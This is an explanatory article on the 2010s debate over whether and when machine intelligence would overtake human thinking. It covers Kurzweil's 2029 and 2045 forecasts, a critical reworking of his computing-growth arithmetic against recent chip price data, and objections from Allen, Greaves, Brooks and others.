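# Is the Singularity Near? The Popular Debate of the 2010s over Machines Overtaking Human Thinking

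## What the singularity is and how the debate over its date began

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which machine intelligence far surpasses human intelligence and changes the world so much that nobody can predict the result. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he predicted that a machine would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come around 2045. For more than a decade afterward, engineers, neuroscientists, philosophers and journalists argued in magazines, newspapers and blogs over whether anything like this would happen and, if so, how soon.

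Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a quantity outgrows every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero, and astrophysicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply it to human history. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word its present meaning in a 1983 magazine column.

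By 2010, the word "singularity" had several meanings, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) discusses in *The Singularity*. Some people meant only that technology was changing faster and faster, with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, the word meant that speed and intelligence would go to infinity. If machines take two years to double their own speed, the faster machines need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinity. He takes the core sense to be one between these two, the "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence that happens because machines design better machines.

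### Three claims under one word

Popular writing mostly used "singularity" for three claims together: that human-level AI will arrive, that the machines will then improve themselves rapidly, and that the world will change beyond recognition. Each claim needs its own argument, because none guarantees the next. Humans have human-level intelligence and have not so far managed to redesign their own brains, so a machine that only equalled us might also fail to redesign itself. A date for human-level AI gives dates for the other two only if someone says how long the later steps take.

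A few terms recur throughout the debate. In machine learning, a branch of AI, programmers give a program many examples instead of writing out the rules for a task, and a procedure adjusts the program's internal settings until its answers are right. Nearly all the systems that caused excitement in the 2010s were narrow AI, meaning that each performed one task or a few related ones and could not apply the skill to anything else. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Superintelligence means a machine far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field; for Chalmers it has to be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel,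 noticed the pattern in 1965, when the interval was about a year; it later became about two. Forecasters liked Moore's law because it gave them a curve they could extend into the future.

Forecasters use "human-level" to mean different things. Chalmers sets the bar at an average human, while Kurzweil uses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A machine could conceivably pass that test some years before it could do every kind of intellectual work, or some years after, so two forecasters who both write "human-level by 2030" may not be predicting the same thing.

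### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each predicted

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

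Good was confident only about the second claim. He was more careful about the first, writing that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He gave the third claim little space, though organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his remark that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". His definition of an ultraintelligent machine starts well above human level, so he offers no separate date for a machine that only equals a person. He guessed that the machine would be made of "vast artificial neural circuitry".

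Vinge (1993) treated the third claim as central in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He described the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Greater-than-human intelligence of any sort would bring it about, and he listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces that join people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense, and he suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier.

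Vinge gave an unusually exact date, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and he acknowledged that this basis was shaky. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had accepted an estimate that computers would equal the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge allowed that if this second minority was right, there might never be a singularity, and that the sign would be hardware improvement levelling off in the early 2000s. If superhuman intelligence did arrive, however, he expected the upheaval to follow quickly, and he wondered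 what the world would look like a month or two later, or a day or two later.

Kurzweil made all three claims but expected the events at different times. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book, hosted by the Kurzweil Library, he expected adequate software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that passes the Turing test by the end of that decade. Machines would then gain access to their own designs and improve them in a cycle that unaided people could not follow. He placed the singularity itself later, in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning, traces that date to an extrapolation of computing hardware combined with a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt society.

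Kurzweil's third claim also differs from Vinge's in content. He describes a period in which growth rates stay finite and the central event is a merger of people with their technology. He thought it hard but possible to say meaningful things about life afterwards, and he makes many such claims in his chapter. He has also kept to the date. In the cover text for one of his later books, Penguin says people will be able to connect their brains directly with AI by 2045.

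These differences fit a division into three schools that Chalmers borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: "intelligence explosion" for Good, "event horizon" for Vinge and "accelerating change" for Kurzweil. An objection can apply to one school without applying to the others. For example, the end of Moore's law would weaken a forecast that extends a hardware curve, but Good's inference from "can design machines" to "can design better machines" involves no such curve.

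"Near" meant a fairly similar number of years to Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, counting from when each was writing. Good looked at most 35 years ahead. Vinge's range was 12 to 37 years. Kurzweil allowed 24 years for a human-level machine and 40 for the singularity. Vinge knew the pattern looked bad, and he repeated the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. He named calendar years so that nobody could accuse him of making a prediction whose date kept moving back.

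### The popular debate, 2008 to 2017

In June 2008, IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of an engineers' professional association, published the first large collection of replies to Kurzweil's book in the general technical press. The special report, *The Singularity* (2008), by Zorpette, Horgan and others, brought together neuroscientists, a roboticist, a science journalist and Vinge himself. Its tone was often mocking, and the phrase "rapture of the geeks" appeared often. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Much of the report dealt with whether a machine could be conscious and whether people could upload their minds to one. Those questions mattered to Kurzweil's hopes of escaping death, but they bear only loosely on when a machine might do a person's intellectual work. The journalist John Horgan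 continued the criticism in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, complaining that the New York Times had written a "puff piece" about a cult.

In February 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson drew public attention by beating two former champions on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. That October the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review. They argued that the study of intelligence slows the further it goes, an effect they called the "complexity brake". Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days.

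In 2012 a program from the University of Toronto won the main yearly image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It used deep learning, a form of machine learning in which data pass through many layers of simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons. The method spread quickly. Even the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought the excitement misplaced, conceded in a 2015 essay that such systems labelled images much better than people in the field would have predicted five years earlier.

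The public alarm of 2014 came instead from warnings that artificial intelligence could be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that year, and the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk and Bill Gates also issued warnings. The warnings put the subject on front pages. They were not evidence about dates, since a person can think superintelligence dangerous and also a century away, but many readers understandably took them to mean that it was close.

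Each year, the website Edge.org put one question to a circle of scientists and writers. In January 2015 it asked what they thought about machines that think, and nearly 200 people answered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, later collected excerpts from the computer scientists' answers in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015). The prompt's wording reflected how far the discussion had moved, since Edge.org treated whether computers can "really" think as a concern of the 1980s and asked what to do about machines that many people thought already existed in some form.

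In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Within weeks the technology reporter John Markoff (2016) wrote in the New York Times, in *When Is the Singularity?*, that it would probably not come in his readers' lifetime. His article conflates the three claims. He set out to correct the misconception that computers will outstrip human capabilities within many of our lifetimes, and his chief evidence was that most AI researchers discounted an "intelligence explosion". But a researcher could doubt the explosion and still expect a human-level machine in thirty years. Markoff's other reasons do bear on the date: biologists lacked a good model of human intelligence for computers to simulate, the field had a long record of broken promises, and Moore's law seemed about to stall.

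The last two essays of this phase appeared in 2017. In April, Wired published "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" by Kevin Kelly, the magazine's founding executive editor. In October, MIT Technology Review published Brooks's "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions", which lists errors that he thought forecasters commonly make.

### Impossible, or only far off

These writers are often grouped as "sceptics", but they disagreed with Kurzweil about quite different things. A few denied that a machine could ever have a mind like ours. Chalmers lists the main philosophical versions of this view. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computer could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no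 mind. In the Edge collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, Noga Arikha (2015) made a related argument that thinking depends on a living body and its emotions, which she did not believe anyone could replicate.

Some of these denials rule out less than they first appear to. Chalmers points out that Penrose and Dreyfus both allow that the brain could be a mechanism, which leaves open an artificial device that works the same way. And if Searle is right, a machine might still design better machines and upend the economy without being conscious, and its lack of consciousness would not delay the singularity.

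Most of the contributors who argued against Kurzweil accepted that thinking machines were possible but disputed the date. Brooks, in the 2008 report, called himself a machine and saw no reason in principle why people could not one day build another with human-level intelligence. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi expected a conscious machine eventually, but thought their science was still a very long way from building one. The physicist Freeman Dyson told Edge that thinking machines were unlikely in the foreseeable future, but added that he was often wrong.

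Others disputed the second and third claims. In an essay that MIRI excerpts, Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, objected that Good's argument "fetishizes" intelligence as a single superpower. He had recently spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he doubted that a mind a thousand times faster would have found one either. Kelly's essay is closest to this group, since he rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines overtake humans. If these critics are right, a human-level machine could arrive on Kurzweil's schedule without leading to a singularity.

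"Not near" could mean as wide a range of dates as "near" did. Markoff's headline meant beyond the reader's lifetime. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in the Edge collection that human-level AI was not around the corner and would take "a generation of talented researchers". If a generation is twenty-five or thirty years, human-level AI would arrive in the early 2040s, more than a decade after Kurzweil's date for it and slightly before his date for the singularity.

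## Kurzweil's argument from the exponential growth of computing

Kurzweil got his date of 2045 for the singularity by projecting the falling price of computation forty years ahead and estimating how much computation a human brain performs. He then chose the year when the machines built in that year alone would have vastly more computing power than all human brains combined. The projection depends on a general claim about technology that he calls the law of accelerating returns.

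### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a form of evolution. Each stage produces more capable methods, which people use to produce the next stage sooner. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous generation of chips. Anything that grows in proportion to its present size grows exponentially, doubling at equal intervals. Kurzweil adds a second feedback, in which people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the intervals between doublings get shorter.

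Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing the speed each offered per $1,000 in constant dollars. The chart uses a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on such a scale, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards because the growth was speeding up. He found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

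He thinks most forecasters miss this because they take an "intuitive linear" view, assuming that the future will move at the pace they have recently seen. When a Nobel laureate told him that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off, Kurzweil answered that this might be right at today's rate of progress. But the rate was doubling every decade, so the hundred years would fit into 25. (If the rate doubles smoothly, the sum actually comes to about thirty, which hardly affects his point.)

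Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the law into equations. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He makes two assumptions:

- V = aW, so computing power is proportional to knowledge.
- dW/dt = bV, so the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power.

Together these assumptions give dW/dt = abW, whose solution is W = W₀ · exp(abt), ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets the resources N that people devote to computing grow exponentially too, and replaces the second assumption with dW/dt = bNV. W then grows as the exponential of an exponential, which matches the upward bend in his chart.

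The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption. Twice the computing power may yield less than twice the rate of discovery, because the easy improvements come first. If the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of computing power, the first model gives growth with the square of time, which is far slower than exponential. The second model still gives exponential growth, but only as long as spending grows exponentially. Kurzweil's chart shows that the second assumption fitted the twentieth century fairly well, but it can't show that the same proportions will hold for the next fifty doublings.

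### How the sums produce 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil next estimates the computing power of the brain, using figures from researchers who worked out what it takes to reproduce one small region and then scaled up. The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the part of the retina that detects edges and motion, which makes about ten million detections a second. A robot vision program needs about a hundred instructions for each detection, so this part of the retina is equivalent to a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Lloyd Watts, who builds simulations of the hearing system, reached the same figure from the computation needed to locate a sound. A University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region that handles skilled movement, gave 10¹⁵.

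To be cautious, Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second as his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. Simulating each neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹, but he thinks that much might be needed only to copy a particular person's mind.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it looks, because all of them start from regions that handle perception or movement and assume that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation per gram or per neuron. Kurzweil replies that the exact number hardly matters. He says the singularity would come about eight years later if his estimate were a thousand times too low, fifteen years later if it were a million times too low, and only twenty-one years later if it were a billion times too low.

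Kurzweil based the 2029 date on his figure for a single brain. In 2005 an ordinary personal computer performed a little more than 10⁹ calculations per second, and his chart projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ per second by 2025. He moved this forward to about 2020 by assuming that people would use special-purpose chips and borrow idle computers over the Internet. He expected the software to take about a decade longer, which put a machine with human abilities at the end of the 2020s, though the software schedule is disputed separately.

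For 2045 he needs all human brains together. The argument, broadly as AI Impacts reconstructs it, runs as follows:

1. One brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. With the population rounded up to ten billion, all human brains perform about 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. People spent more than $10¹¹ a year on computation in 2005 and will spend $10¹² a year by 2030.
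4. So in the early 2030s people will buy 10¹² / 10³ = 10⁹ lots of $1,000 each year. That makes 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains.
5. Machines with the same capacity as people will achieve more, because they share skills, remember accurately and always run at full capacity.
6. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. A year's purchases will then come to 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
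7. An addition of that size transforms human capability, so the singularity comes in 2045.

The multiplication is correct, and premises 2, 3 and 6 use the book's figures, but those figures don't lie on one smooth curve. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ is a billionfold increase, which takes about 30 doublings because 2³⁰ is about a billion. The table uses 2032 for "early 2030s".

| What $1,000 buys, calculations per second | Doublings | Years | Implied doubling time |
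|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ (2005) to 10¹⁶ (2025) | 23 | 20 | 10 months |
| 10¹⁶ (2025) to 10¹⁷ (2032) | 3 | 7 | 25 months |
| 10¹⁷ (2032) to 10²⁶ (2045) | 30 | 13 | 5 months |

The law of accelerating returns doesn't explain why growth should slow sharply after 2025 and then speed up fivefold. The most likely explanation is that the early-2030s figure of 10¹⁷ is deliberately low. Kurzweil mentions in the same passage that special-purpose chips and borrowed computers would raise it to about 10²⁰. Reaching the mid-2040s figure from there would take 20 doublings of about eight months each, which fits the rest of his curve much better. But then only the early-2030s figure is cautious, and the date of the singularity depends on the 2045 figure.

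The date also depends heavily on the doubling time getting shorter. Getting from 10⁹ in 2005 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes about 56 doublings in 40 years, an average of eight and a half months each. When Kurzweil wrote the book, he put the current doubling time at about 400 days. Had it stayed there, the same 56 doublings would have taken until the mid-2060s. The second level of exponential growth, the most speculative part of the law, therefore brings the singularity forward by roughly twenty years.

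### Why a billion times?

AI Impacts asks why the singularity should come at a billion times human capacity, a question that arises even if all of Kurzweil's figures are right. On his numbers, people in the early 2030s would be adding the equivalent of the whole human race's brainpower every year, but he says this is not yet profound enough to count as the singularity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why that would not transform the world if the growth of the mid-2040s would. It suggests that a billion makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. On that reading, the argument gives a latest date for the upheaval, 2045, but no best guess.

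AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares the computers made in one year with all the brains alive that year, when he should count every computer in use. This omission makes little difference. If production doubles every year and no machine wears out, the total stock is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … times the current year's output, which is never more than double that output. An error of one doubling moves the date on Kurzweil's curve by a year at most. Premise 5 has a more serious gap, since a machine could have several advantages over people and still be worse overall.

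Kelly raised a related problem in his 2006 online essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". An exponential curve is smooth and has no special moment. If you plot computing power from 1965 to 2005, the line looks flat for decades and then shoots up near the end. A plot from 2005 to 2045 with a different vertical scale looks the same, with the steep part forty years later. The position of the bend depends on where the chart stops, so people in any decade could believe that it was just ahead of them.

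Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepted the mathematics. He explained that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can't easily see. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon. He compared the Singularity with the growth of the Internet. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the early network grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in a few years. Its later growth from 10 million to 80 million followed a curve of the same shape but had vastly greater consequences.

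This answers Kelly well, because a quantity that changes smoothly can cross a level that matters for reasons outside the curve, as water does when it warms steadily to boiling point. Physics sets the boiling point, and the estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ roughly set the level for one brain. But the argument still lacks a comparable basis for the level of a billion times all human brains, where Kurzweil offers only his judgement that the change would be profound.

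The arbitrary choice of threshold matters more when growth is slower. If the threshold were a million times human capacity instead of a billion, the singularity would come ten doublings earlier. At eight months per doubling, that is less than seven years, so the choice makes little difference to Kurzweil's argument. If growth were slower, the same change could move the date by decades.

### Whether the curve will continue

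Some critics denied that technology in general was accelerating. Nordmann compared his life with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, while he was born in 1956 and had mainly seen the rise of computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, likewise thought that progress in transport and energy had slowed. These observations count against the law of accelerating returns as a law about all technology. They weaken the dating argument less, because it depends only on the price of computing continuing to fall.

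More often, critics said that exponential growth always ends. In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which the number of splitting atoms doubles until the fuel runs out or the blast throws it apart. Bess also tries to show that Kurzweil's claim leads to absurdity. If progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, then in three and a half, the fifteenth doubling arrives after about 27 years and takes around eight hours. But this series accelerates faster than the rule Kurzweil gave in 2001, under which the rate of progress doubles every ten years. Under that rule, successive blocks of twenty years' progress at the starting rate take about 12.5 years, then 6.6, then 4.5. The blocks get shorter, but they don't halve each time, and none shrinks to hours within a lifetime.

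Kurzweil never claimed that growth could go on forever. He calculates that a one-kilogram computer working near the limits of physics could perform at least 10⁴² calculations per second, sixteen powers of ten more than the 10²⁶ he needs. Bess's chain reaction also stops, but only after the explosion. To challenge Kurzweil's date, a critic has to explain why growth would stop before it reaches the level he needs.

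Moore's law could not continue forever, because engineers had kept it going by making components smaller, and components can't shrink below a few atoms. Kurzweil agreed, and in 2001 he expected it to end by 2019. But he argued that Moore's law was only the fifth in a series of technologies, or "paradigms", that had carried the growth of computing. The first four were electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each followed an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off, and a new technology took over as the old one stalled. In 2005 he expected the sixth to be three-dimensional computing with molecules, probably carbon nanotubes.

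The technologist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked data points to suit the curve. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replies that adding more machines only makes the trend clearer, and asks whether anyone thinks a device from 1901 offered better value than one from 2001. Nobody does, but that only shows that computing got cheaper, and the predicted date of the Singularity depends on how fast the price falls. Computing changed its underlying technology four times in a century, which makes a fifth change plausible but doesn't guarantee that the next technology will be ready when the old one reaches its limits, or that it will improve at the same pace. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil himself said that anyone extending an exponential must first check that the technologies to support it are available and won't saturate.

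Nordmann adds that Moore's law held so regularly partly because the chip industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep to it. If so, the growth lasts as long as companies find it worth paying for.

In MIT Technology Review in 2017, Brooks gave an example of exponential growth that stopped. In the early 2000s he had used the storage of Apple's iPod to show sponsors how fast technology was changing. For $400 or less, a buyer got 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Doubling every year from there would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256 and cost much more than $400. Growth stopped long before engineers met a physical limit, because people had enough room for all their music, apps, photos and videos.

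Brooks slightly overstated the growth rate, because storage had doubled four times in five years, not five times. At that pace the 2017 figure would be about 41,000 gigabytes, still 160 times too high. Kurzweil could also reply that he measures what a dollar buys, while Brooks measures how much storage Apple chose to put into a device. Still, the example shows a way for exponential growth to end that doesn't involve the physical limits set by atoms. Whether it applies to computing depends on whether buyers ever decide they have enough.

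Brooks also doubted that the abilities of AI systems would grow on a schedule, even if hardware kept improving. Moore's law worked, he argued, because a digital circuit only has to detect whether a charge is present or absent, and that difference stays clear as the parts get smaller, until there are too few electrons. He saw nothing comparable in AI, where deep learning had taken thirty years to succeed and there was no law for predicting when the next such advance would come.

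Aaronson thought the trends were more fragile than Kurzweil did, but his main reason for doubt came from research in theoretical computer science, where people can often state a problem exactly, know what would count as a solution and still have no idea how far away it is. With human-level AI, even some easier questions were still unanswered. Forced to guess, he expected the work to take many centuries or even millennia, though he allowed for surprises, and he doubted that the singularity would come before 2300.

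In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky agreed that Moore's law was useless for predicting when AI would arrive, but rejected Aaronson's conclusion. He wrote that not knowing how to build something makes it feel remote, but that this feeling isn't evidence that it is remote. Heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years away or impossible when it was a century off, and still did when it was five years off. If Yudkowsky is right, rejecting Kurzweil's curve removes one reason to expect AI by 2029 but doesn't support a date like 2300.

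### What a dollar of computing buys now

Most AI systems now run on graphics processors (GPUs) or other chips designed for AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured the performance per dollar of AI chips acquired between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Adjusted for inflation, it rose by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

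Other measures give similar rates. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the raw speed of AI chips, regardless of price, has risen by 36 per cent a year. An older Epoch AI survey lists published doubling times for speed per dollar of 2.3 years for ordinary processors and, in another estimate, 4.4 years. All of these are slower than the one-year doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2001, so the doubling time has lengthened, although his law required it to shorten. These figures omit gains from better software, which often makes programs run much faster on the same hardware, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out. The price-based figures also exclude the cost of electricity and cooling.

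Computing did move to a new paradigm in a sense, though not the one Kurzweil expected. Rahman attributes the improvement to more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI, all still using silicon. Kurzweil had expected gains from special-purpose chips, but as an addition to his main curve.

Kurzweil's chart projected 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's figure for late 2025 is 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, a unit that multiplies the number of operations by the number of binary digits in each. For calculations with 16-digit binary numbers, which are common in AI, that is about 9 × 10¹³ per second for $1,000, or about a hundredth of his projection. Computing power per dollar has doubled about sixteen times since 2005, rather than the twenty-three he expected. The comparison is rough because the 2005 figure describes a general-purpose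 computer, while the 2025 figure is only the peak speed of an AI chip, which tends to overstate the performance of recent machines.

Reaching 10²⁶ for $1,000 from this level would take about 40 more doublings. At 1.7 years per doubling, that would happen in the 2090s, with a plausible range from the early 2080s to the late 2110s. Reaching it by 2045 would require the doubling time to fall to six months and stay there for twenty years. The slower pace also weakens Kurzweil's assurance about errors in his brain estimate. If his estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand, the delay at today's pace would be 17 years instead of eight. For a factor of a billion, it would be 51 years instead of 21.

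The total amount of computing has grown far faster than these figures suggest, because buyers have spent much more on chips. Epoch AI's table shows quarterly spending on AI chips rising from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, a factor of 16. Over the same period, a dollar's worth of chips became about 2.5 times as powerful, so buyers were acquiring about 40 times as much computing power per quarter by the end. That is a doubling roughly every six months, the pace needed to stay on Kurzweil's curve, but three-quarters of the doublings came from higher spending. The computation a company can use to train a single AI system depends on the same two factors and on how long it runs the chips, so it can also grow much faster than chips get cheaper.

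Growth from spending can't continue for as long. AI chip purchases for 2025 total about $196 billion, so Kurzweil's premise of $1 trillion a year on all computing by 2030 looks reasonable. Those chips perform about 1.5 × 10²² calculations per second. If buyers are spending $1 trillion a year on AI chips alone by 2032, and price-performance keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, a year's purchases would perform about 10²⁴ calculations per second, one per cent of the 10²⁶ that Kurzweil expected. Making up the difference with money alone would cost nearly $100 trillion a year, comparable to world economic output.

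The slowdown matters much less for the 2029 date. Kurzweil based his forecast on the computing power $1,000 would buy because he was thinking of personal computers, but the first human-level machine doesn't have to be cheap. At late-2025 prices, 10¹⁶ calculations per second cost about $115,000 in chips. Even the 10¹⁹ needed to simulate every neuron in detail would cost about $115 million, a small fraction of what the industry spends in a quarter. If Kurzweil's estimates for the brain are anywhere near right, companies already own enough hardware for a human-level machine, and whether one arrives by 2029 depends on the software.

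## Whether human-level software must wait for an understanding of the brain

Kurzweil allowed about ten years for software to catch up with hardware. Allen and Greaves argued in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (October 2011) that it would take far longer. They granted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would require much smarter software, not just faster machines running existing software. They thought nobody could write such software without a scientific account of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to work out. They expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

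### Three routes to the software

The essay is easier to assess as a list of premises. Following the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), it runs roughly like this:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, people need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a working copy of a brain, or an equivalent that they build from scratch.
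3. The understanding is unlikely by 2045, because it would take a massive acceleration of brain science, and brain science shows no sign of one.
4. A working copy is unlikely by 2045, because even with good scans, modellers would need to know how the parts behave, and they know little about this.
5. An equivalent built from scratch is unlikely by 2045, because AI research is far from producing one and isn't speeding up.
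6. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because three unlikely routes can together offer about an even chance of success. If each had a 20 per cent chance and the three were independent, at least one would succeed 49 per cent of the time. Allen and Greaves need a reason why all three would fail together, and they offer the complexity brake.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) use the term "complexity brake" for the way science gets harder as it advances. They argue that researchers who go deeper into a natural system need more and more specialised knowledge, and have to keep expanding their theories in more complicated ways. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* (2011) summarises their evidence from neuroscience, where each improvement in imaging had revealed unexpected intricacies. Allen and Greaves add that breakthroughs come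 irregularly. A field can progress slowly for years until an insight makes researchers reconsider what they thought was settled, and no curve can predict when that will happen.

A brake of this kind doesn't have to stop progress. Suppose each step in understanding takes twice as much work as the last, while the total work that scientists have put in doubles every two years. They then complete one step every two years, which is steady progress without the acceleration that Kurzweil expected. Between 2011 and 2045 they would complete 17 steps, enough if human-level software is ten steps away but not if it is thirty. So even a critic who is right about the brake can't use it to rule out human-level software by 2045 without some idea of how many steps remain.

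Allen and Greaves compared the second route, copying a brain, to simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. They thought the same was true of brains. Researchers had made hundreds of attempts to link simulated neurons together, and had always needed to know a great deal about what the neurons did, how their connections changed and how groups of them processed signals.

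The economist Robin Hanson thought this argument was confused. In *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, he replied that a detailed enough simulation of a bird's body would fly, whether or not the programmer knew why. You need to understand a system to know which details you can safely leave out, but not if you can include them all, just as you can play a recording of a song without understanding the song. Cannon (2011) similarly argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand.

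Hanson is right in principle, but it's hard to know whether a recording of a brain has all the details. A microphone captures everything a listener hears, but a wiring map of a dead brain doesn't directly show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with use. Someone therefore has to know enough about neurons to decide what to measure.

On the third route, Allen and Greaves pointed to how brittle existing programs were. A chess program couldn't use its skill to play another game, and a medical program with a vast store of facts about the body couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

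### Kurzweil's reply

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book whose title Allen was playing on. Kurzweil said he had written the book specifically to answer critics who thought that software was not progressing or that the brain was too complicated. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints his main answers with the passages he was answering.

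Allen and Greaves had written that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared the law to those of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict where one molecule of a gas will go, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. Similarly, he argued, nobody can predict a single technology project, yet the overall price and capacity of computing follow a smooth path. He pointed again to his succession of paradigms to answer the objection that such laws stop working.

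The comparison with a gas suits the price of computing better than brain science. A gas is predictable because it has an enormous number of molecules and no single one matters much. Progress in chips is a bit similar, because it comes from thousands of engineers making small improvements. If understanding the brain depends on a handful of big insights, as Allen and Greaves thought, progress is harder to predict because there is much less to average over.

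Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He wanted researchers to learn how each type of neuron works, then how the larger modules connect, and to use what they found as a source of AI methods. He therefore couldn't argue, as Hanson did, that simulation would make such understanding unnecessary. He agreed with Allen and Greaves that the brain would be useful to researchers only once they understood how it processed information, but disagreed about how soon that would happen.

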